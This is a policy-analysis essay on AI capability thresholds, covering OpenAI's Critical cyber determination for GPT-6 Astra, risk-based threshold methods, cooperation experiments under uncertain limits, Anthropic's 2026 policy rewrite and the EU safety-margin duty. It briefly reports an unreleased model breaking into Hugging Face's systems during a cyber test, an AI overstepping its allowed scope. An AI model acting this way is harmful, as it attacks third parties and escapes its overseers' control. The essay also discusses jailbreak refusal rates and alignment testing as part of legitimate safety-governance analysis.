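On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had already reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

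The evidence for Astra was stronger than for GPT-5.3-Codex, though some of it was flawed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two zero-days.

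In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results clearly show that the model can find and exploit zero-days. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and generalising from a browser and an operating system takes judgement. OpenAI's policy allows for such judgement, since the company bases its decision on all the evidence, not only test scores.

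The precautionary announcement gave OpenAI more than three weeks to strengthen its controls before it was confident that the model was Critical. OpenAI had also slowed its work after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay to the largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

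OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls, though the policy seems to describe a complete halt. The partial pause followed the policy only if the new controls counted as the standard for Critical models. Astra went from being considered possibly Critical to being released in 27 days. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was still rewriting it.

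### Starting from an acceptable risk

OpenAI's wording does not explain why a model that automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets poses too much risk while a slightly weaker one does not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to justify such a choice. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Analysts would then build a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm. Finally, they would set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

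The method's main attraction is that it starts from harm to the public. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that harm is. That can make a threshold too strict if, for example, attackers are unlikely to get access to the model. A common measure of harm also lets a company compare dangers and notice if it is accepting a much greater risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

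Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along, but the company can still produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result.

They do not rely on this method alone, mainly because AI risk estimates are unreliable. There is a lack of past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and weak points in society. People also disagree about how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept an annual probability of between one in a million and one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

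Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them. Companies would still make most decisions by comparing test results with capability thresholds, and could rely more on risk estimates if those estimates improve. This is sensible, but it leaves a company free to set aside an inconvenient estimate on the grounds that it is uncertain. Publishing the estimate and the reasons for departing from it would make this freedom harder to abuse.

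### Attacks, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the method to cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

They compare this harm with a baseline without AI and add up the differences across ten types of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, and much lower if only approved users have access. It is 2 if anyone can download the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

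One of the ten types is ransomware against large companies, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. The baseline assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million of damage each:

50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion

The paper assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000. It takes their success rate from the model's 6 completed attacks in 10 on the test range:

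5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

With public access, the model would therefore add $12 billion of harm a year through this type of attack. Under the paper's release factors, the figure would be $24 billion for downloadable weights, $6.6 billion for public access with safety filters, and $108 million for access limited to approved users.

This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the new attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded in 60 percent of their 50,000 attempts instead of 50 percent, the total would rise by $20 billion to $32 billion, even though the model is the same.

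The success rate is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues separately estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack, such as getting in and moving through the network, and multiply the results. This gives 8.4 percent instead of 60, and would reduce the added harm from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They acknowledge that the sevenfold gap is an open question. It may be partly because the stage estimates come from a study of ransomware against smaller businesses, whereas the test range measures the takeover of a corporate network.

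### The proposed minimum threshold

The paper estimates that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across all ten types of attack. It proposes a much simpler minimum threshold, under which a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole 32-step attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

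Fixing the budget matters because models do better when they can process more text, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off at 100 million tokens. A model that fails the test might succeed for an attacker who has a larger budget.

Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at a single success because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success marks a real change in ability. They also thought a threshold of zero would be easier to defend than one of, say, 5 percent. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success always meets that condition with the interval they specify, so one lucky attempt can still decide the outcome.

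Misses are a greater problem. A model with a 5 percent success rate has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts, and even one with a 25 percent success rate has about a 6 percent chance. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing the model with the 5 percent success rate falls to about 21 percent.

Under the proposed threshold, OpenAI would also have acted later than it did. GPT-5.3-Codex never completed the attack in ten attempts, but OpenAI had already treated it as High in February. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, also failed every time, although it completed more steps on average (16, compared with about 11).

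The harm model did not produce this threshold. Anterola and colleagues state that the threshold would stand even if their dollar figures changed, because it depends on the first completed attack. If the acceptable limit were $1 billion a year, the ransomware example considered alone would give a capability threshold of 5 percent, because 5,000 extra attempts would cause $1 billion in harm if 5 percent succeeded at $4 million each. The paper uses the $1 billion figure for comparison, borrowing it from a California law that applies it to single incidents.

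That threshold disappears once the other types of attack are included. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, business email fraud and simple malware, which does not depend on success on the test range. By the paper's figures, public access to a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the limit. Restricting access to approved users would keep the total below $1 billion even if the model succeeded every time. So, with the other assumptions held fixed, the method can be used to decide who should have access to a model, but it gives no level of ability at which that decision would change.

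### How far the answer moves

The estimate of added harm is proportional to the baseline. The paper's baseline is $500 billion a year in global damage from cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report. The table applies the same method to each figure.

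| Baseline damage a year | Added harm, public access | Added harm, public access with filters | Added harm, approved users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (reported losses) | $2.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $0.06 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $0.32 billion |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $78.7 billion | $0.63 billion |

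Public access exceeds the $1 billion limit in every row, whichever baseline is used, but the baseline affects how effective the safeguards need to be. With the central baseline, they would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. That figure rises to 7.4 percent with the lowest baseline in the confidence interval and falls to 0.7 percent with the highest.

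For comparison, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, so it did not refuse 8.5 percent. Attackers' real access could be lower, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and has further safeguards that can block requests the model accepts, or higher, because an attacker can keep trying until a request works. Anterola and colleagues want independent audits to measure how well such safeguards work together.

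The conclusion about approved users is less certain because it depends on release factors that the researchers chose without data. If those factors were slightly more than three times as high, the central estimate would exceed $1 billion. Most of the other inputs are also assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks completed on the test range | 6 of 10 | Measured on a simulated network |
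| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | Total from 859,532 complaints |
| Global damage | $500 billion | Estimated from surveys and security spending |
| Damage from each type of attack | $12–100 billion | Assumed, to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 2–20% | Assumed |
| Release factor | Nearly 0 to 2 | Assumed |

Even the global estimate is an imperfect measure of the model's input, which is the damage from successful attacks without AI. The estimate includes spending on defence, and it may include attacks in which criminals already used AI.

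Some of the assumptions exaggerate the harm. The estimate leaves out the ways AI helps defenders, such as detecting phishing or repairing flaws. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from high-volume crime, about $18 billion in harm would remain with public access. Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. If models can run attacks without people, the number of attempts could grow by much more than 20 percent.

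The factor for keeping a model inside the company also looks too low. The paper sets it close to zero, which accounts for misuse by staff, break-ins and theft of the model, but not for a model that attacks someone during testing, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's policy covers this danger by requiring safeguards against a High model's own actions when the company uses it internally on a large scale.

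The choice of limit can matter more than any of these inputs. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" of economic damage. OpenAI does not present that as an acceptable yearly total, but with a limit of $200 billion a year instead of $1 billion, the estimate for public access would fall below the limit in every row of the first table. These two limits differ by a factor of 200, whereas the estimate varies by a factor of ten across the baseline's confidence interval.

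### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues give no such estimate for biological weapons because they have no data for any of the three terms. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and any casualty figure would be hypothetical. Researchers can use later attack records to correct a wrong estimate for ransomware, but they cannot do this for attacks that have never happened.

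The companies' lower thresholds for biology are worded more alike than their cyber thresholds, since the biology ones all concern help for people with limited skills or resources. But biology has no test comparable to the cyber range. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers every stage of an attack, still distinguishes between the best models and has been checked by outsiders.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage would help only if researchers knew those chances. They would also have to account for attackers who have several ways to complete a stage. If there are three independent ways to obtain a material and each works 10 percent of the time, an attacker who can try all three has about a 27 percent chance of obtaining it. A model that includes only one of them would underestimate the risk.

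The paper does describe how a biological threshold could work. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much AI raises the chance of success at each practical stage that holds attackers back, such as obtaining materials or preparing the weapon. A computer would then combine these ranges in many simulated scenarios. The threshold would apply if at least a tenth of the scenarios showed a large enough increase in the overall chance of success, for example a doubling. As in the marine mammal rule, greater uncertainty would usually make the limit stricter, because wider ranges put more scenarios above the chosen increase. But nobody has yet collected the expert estimates, so companies cannot use this threshold.

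## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and experiments on cooperation with an unknown limit

Companies that don't know where a limit lies may also struggle to cooperate to stay below it. Economists have studied this problem in laboratory experiments that ask groups to pay into a common fund to prevent a shared loss, sometimes without telling them how much money is needed. The results are relevant to Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy in February 2026, which the company said it made partly because uncertain thresholds had failed to create agreement about the risks.

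### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran the best-known version with students in Germany and published it in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Each player in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips to a shared fund. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each, and players kept the money for any they did not contribute. Every chip in the fund paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a sum from a separate €20 endowment.

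Barrett and Dannenberg compared four treatments. In the first, players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. In the second, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, they knew the loss, but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The fourth had both kinds of uncertainty. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and announced how much they planned to give, but neither was binding.

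Nearly all the groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, and not knowing the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone plans to give 15 chips. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95 (€1 minus the €0.05 it would have returned) but brings the total to 149 and loses €15. Nobody gains by holding back as long as the others give their 15, but a player who contributes alone wastes money. Economists call this a coordination problem, because the players want the same outcome and only need confidence that the others will contribute.

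If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a player who holds back a chip still saves €0.95, but now raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average. The group, however, gains €2 from each extra chip in that range, twice the chip's price. If all ten players gave everything, each would end with €30, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by contributing less, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all contributed everything.

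| What is uncertain | Saved by holding back one €1 chip | Average cost to that player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | €0.95 | €15 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | €0.95 | €15 |
| The threshold (145 to 155) | €0.95 | €1.50 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | €0.95 | €0.15 |

The third row suggests that a little uncertainty should do no harm. With these payoffs, holding back becomes worthwhile once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) by varying the width of the range around 150. Behaviour changed sharply at a certain width. Groups with a narrower range often avoided the loss, while groups with a wider one almost never did. Research that narrows the range may therefore have no effect on cooperation until the range is narrower than that.

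### What other experiments add

A later experiment, *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, by Dannenberg and other colleagues (2015), also found that groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold and generally did worse when they did not. They did worst when they also did not know the odds of each possible threshold. AI developers are in that position because there is no agreed probability distribution for the true limit. Groups coped better when some members made early, credible contributions.

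Uncertainty about the size of a loss is harmless only if players are sure that missing the target will bring a serious one. Manfred Milinski and colleagues showed this in 2008 with groups of six who had to collect €120 over ten rounds. When missing the target meant a 90 percent chance of losing their remaining money, half the groups reached it. At 50 percent, one group in ten did, and at 10 percent none did. Barrett and Dannenberg's players always stood to lose at least €10. Some people in AI doubt that a catastrophe would happen, so they may be more like Milinski's players who faced a 50 or 10 percent chance of loss.

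The result also depends on the stakes. The economist Michael McBride showed in a 2006 theoretical paper that wider uncertainty about a threshold can raise contributions when the prize is valuable enough. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with the widest range, a loss of €100 instead of €15 would make each chip worth €1 to its owner in reduced risk, slightly more than the €0.95 saved by holding it back. Players would then have a reason to keep giving once the group had reached the bottom of the range. The experiments therefore show that an unknown limit defeats cooperation when each player's share of the harm is small compared with the cost of precaution, but not that it always does.

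All these players were strangers risking small sums in a laboratory, and those in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment contributed only once. Companies deal with each other for years and can respond to what rivals do. But in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite the 2014 experiment and consider its lesson "equally relevant" to AI capability thresholds. Disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action.

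### What Anthropic had hoped thresholds would do

Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would reduce risk by making staff finish the safeguards before releasing a model, and by leading rivals to copy the policy. When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic also hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected their action to be essential at the higher thresholds, where one company could not provide adequate protection alone.

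In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. The policy had pushed the company to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such policies.

Anthropic mostly failed to build the agreement it had hoped for. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, most obviously in the "zone of ambiguity" in biology. It could add safeguards in response to its own doubts, but those doubts were "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and higher-level requirements that it could not meet alone. It could have made those requirements easy to meet by defining them loosely, but thought this would go against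 the policy's purpose.

### Plans for the company and recommendations for the industry

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
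| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep at least ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on specific threats | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security against theft by states |
| Automated AI research | Research stronger security, log critical work, test models' alignment and publish the findings | Show the same for top state-backed teams and for insiders, including the chief executive |

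The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the recommendations widens further down the table. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons continuously but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, its plan consists mainly of projects and monitoring, while the recommendation calls for a convincing argument that catastrophe is unlikely.

The most contested change concerned pausing. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this language implied a pause whenever safeguards fell short, and that the new policy removes it.

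The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any case where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore describe the change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

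The policy replaced the pause with two kinds of publication. Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models would pose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out nonbinding goals, on which Anthropic publicly grades itself.

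One of those goals was to build a method that found jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in Anthropic's public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October, almost three months early. That is real progress, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar arrangement in 2016 by letting players review each other's promises. The reviews led groups to set higher targets and promise more, but had little effect on how much they contributed.

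### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still commits to delaying its models in two situations that depend on its competitors. Both situations concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have passed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
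| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

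None of these rows requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the omission is deliberate, but an unsafe release also seems most likely then. The second row doesn't apply if even one developer is careless. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be 41 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

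Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic strengthened safeguards when it was uncertain about a model, but now it is free to proceed when it is uncertain about competitors. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was close behind. That would have given it a reason to collect and publish such evidence.

The policy has changed four times since February, mostly in its details. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whether or not the policy required it. Later that month, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version, 3.4, requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public risk report. It also narrows internal access to the unredacted report. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to it, but the company now has to share it with at least 200 employees and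 give the rest a version with minimal redactions.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

A developer has an incentive to decide that its model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would have burdensome consequences. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, and its incentive to avoid that declaration might have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

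This can matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, 40 of them to the developer, and that a pause would prevent the harm but cause the developer a loss of 20 units. The pause is worthwhile for society if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 20 percent, but for the developer only if it exceeds 50 percent. If the evidence supports any figure from 10 to 60 percent, staff can honestly settle on 35 percent and conclude that a pause is not justified.

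If adequate safeguards cost 2 units instead of 20, society would want them when the chance exceeded 2 percent, and the developer would want them when it exceeded 5 percent. A developer that put the chance at 35 percent would therefore apply them. This may help explain why Anthropic was willing to take precautions with Claude Opus 4, whose safeguards it could afford, and why it doubted that the same approach would work at higher levels.

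The evidence that this incentive distorted a judgement is suggestive at best. The one-sided follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with distortion. So is the timing of Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the new research threshold, since the consequences of meeting it had by then become lighter. But Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal between February and November, and METR had agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

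The November announcement also shows that the incentive can work in the opposite direction, since Anthropic made it in a filing for investors, who might welcome faster research. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's report on an earlier version of the filing, notes that sceptics might take such warnings for marketing. But Anthropic did little to publicise the final determination. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

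Reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold makes it easier for a developer to be candid, but the threshold then protects people less. A better remedy is to keep the consequences and have someone other than the developer make the judgement. Fisheries law partly does this, because a council cannot set a catch limit above its scientists' recommendation. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

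The current policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the research threshold. Anthropic has gone further in practice, since METR reviewed its August report before the company had declared any model past the threshold. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reviews, though METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so.

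### The case for and against the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the policy's biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Williams and Freund summarise his defence as being that the strongest security standards are not currently achievable and "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". On this view, a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

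This argument is reasonable but rests on a prediction. Anthropic concedes that no developer has yet paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. How much influence a company loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts and whether customers, staff and governments reward the company for it. The argument also does not explain why Anthropic had to give up promises that were easy to keep. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

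They were rather negative about the rewrite at first and became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because the second would have encouraged the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. They also value the risk reports, which cover models used only inside the company.

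They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying the release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing comparable reports, and that Anthropic will be assessing its own work.

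SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, lowered Anthropic's rating after the company revised its policy in 2024, arguing that qualitative descriptions had replaced precise commitments that outsiders could check. The 2026 version went further in the same direction. It no longer specifies the safeguards needed for future capabilities and instead calls for a strong argument. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

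The exception in the old policy weakens the claim that Anthropic abandoned a firm promise. It does not excuse the company for letting people believe the promise was firm, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Their case for honesty is persuasive about the pause, but it does not justify dropping the stricter default for uncertain cases.

### A delay without a promise

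In October 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted Anthropic's investor documents as showing that the company would not slow development on its own. On 30 November, however, Anthropic did slow development on its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

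Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was not a response to any incident. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This counts against Mengesha and colleagues' assumption that a firm with duties to shareholders "cannot bear unilateral cost", but one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, particularly for a newly listed company. The delay is also short. Anthropic once estimated that effective compute grows 35-fold a year. At that rate, the world's best model would gain a factor of about 1.5 in six weeks.

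In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies and limits on the speed of development. This partly answers Williams and Freund, who had argued that a company blaming a collective problem should press harder for regulation. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, so it is offering a small contribution alone and a larger one if everybody has to make it.

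### How well the games fit AI companies

The experiments support part of Anthropic's account. Its models might pass a dangerous limit, nobody knows where the limit is, and its precautions did not bring about the joint action it had hoped for, although some companies adopted similar classifiers. But Anthropic mainly describes a failure to persuade others that the danger was real, because test results were ambiguous. Barrett and Dannenberg's players all knew that they would suffer a loss if the group gave too little, and they had the same information about the threshold. They still held back chips because each one brought too little benefit to the player who contributed it. Better tests might persuade sceptical companies of the danger and still leave them with the same incentive to contribute too little.

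Companies also differ in ways that the players did not. One may fear an attack with its model far more than another, and most of the victims would be members of the public. Suppose one player in the game with the widest range would lose €100 and the other nine would lose €15. That player gains from giving expensive chips if the others have already given a total of 100 chips. If the others give nothing, the group falls 80 chips short of the bottom of the range even if that player gives all 20. A company that takes the danger seriously can be in either position, and Anthropic wrote its policy on the assumption that it may be in the second.

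Agreement is even harder when companies have different beliefs about where the limit is. A company that thinks the true limit is far above today's models will see no reason to contribute. Narrowing each company's range of estimates would not help if the ranges did not overlap.

The experiments also pool players' contributions, so one player can make up for another. With AI, a single developer with weak safeguards might cause a catastrophe that extra care by others would not prevent. That strengthens the argument for rules that cover every developer. It also weakens the argument that a company should wait for all the others to be careful before being careful itself, because its own model could cause the catastrophe.

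Governments can take some useful steps without settling where the limit is. Mengesha and colleagues rated the abilities a state would need in an AI crisis and found that coordination between institutions ranked highly under most of the strategies they considered. They stress that this result is tentative because they had rated only 13 of 65 abilities. Governments could also change incentives directly by attaching a penalty to a line they choose. In the experiment with an unknown threshold, a fine of more than €0.95 for each chip a player withheld would have made giving worthwhile for everyone.

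## The legal duty to apply a safety margin

The European Union can now fine AI developers that fail to control severe risks from their most advanced models, but it lets each developer decide where the limits lie. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, calls for a "safety margin", the legal term for a safety buffer, but doesn't specify how large it should be or how to calculate it.

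### What the Code requires

The Code gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for companies whose models could cause large-scale harm. Measure 4.1 requires these companies to define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk. The tiers are capability thresholds, although developers may also consider risk estimates or how a model tends to behave. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

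The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three sources of uncertainty. The model may improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, either because testers did not bring out the model's full ability or for other reasons, and the past inaccuracy of similar assessments is grounds for doubt. The safeguards may also fail if someone gets around them or turns them off.

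Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was meant to cover the first two uncertainties but not the third. The Code doesn't expressly mention that a tier might be in the wrong place because nobody knows where serious harm begins, but its wording about assessments is broad enough to include this.

A developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included. If it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before that happens, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that includes "details of the safety margins" and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, but the public may see only a summary.

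### Who has to comply, and since when

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed the Code, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

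The law itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signatories of the Code have promised to apply a safety margin as part of doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But a signatory that ignored the margin would weaken its case that it had complied with the law.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The AI Office can also demand access to a model for testing or ask a company to withdraw it.

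The European Commission (2026) prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough. Checking a margin takes expert staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### A margin without a size

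A developer could derive a figure from the Code's list. Suppose it measures capability in effective compute and needs a margin that lasts the six months until its next report. By Anthropic's informal estimate, improvements after training would add a factor of about 1.7 over that period. If the developer's testers once missed a technique worth a factor of five, a margin covering both would be about 8.7, which is larger than Anthropic's old buffer. A second developer might assume that its testers would miss only a factor of 1.5 and arrive at 2.6, and both developers could call their margins appropriate.

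A developer would have to deal with safeguard failure separately, perhaps by setting a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, because this scale measures capability rather than the chance that an attacker gets around a filter.

There is little public evidence of how signatories calculate their margins. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared five companies' policies with Measure 4.1 and found mostly qualitative thresholds. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy at the time that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical and biological weapons. It kept a list of specific capabilities that worried it, but shared it only with selected organisations.

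xAI was the exception. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are measurable, but the first shows how reliably a model refuses, not what it is able to do, so it can't replace the capability tier that the Code requires. The institute also found that xAI had not connected its figures to particular threats or safeguards.

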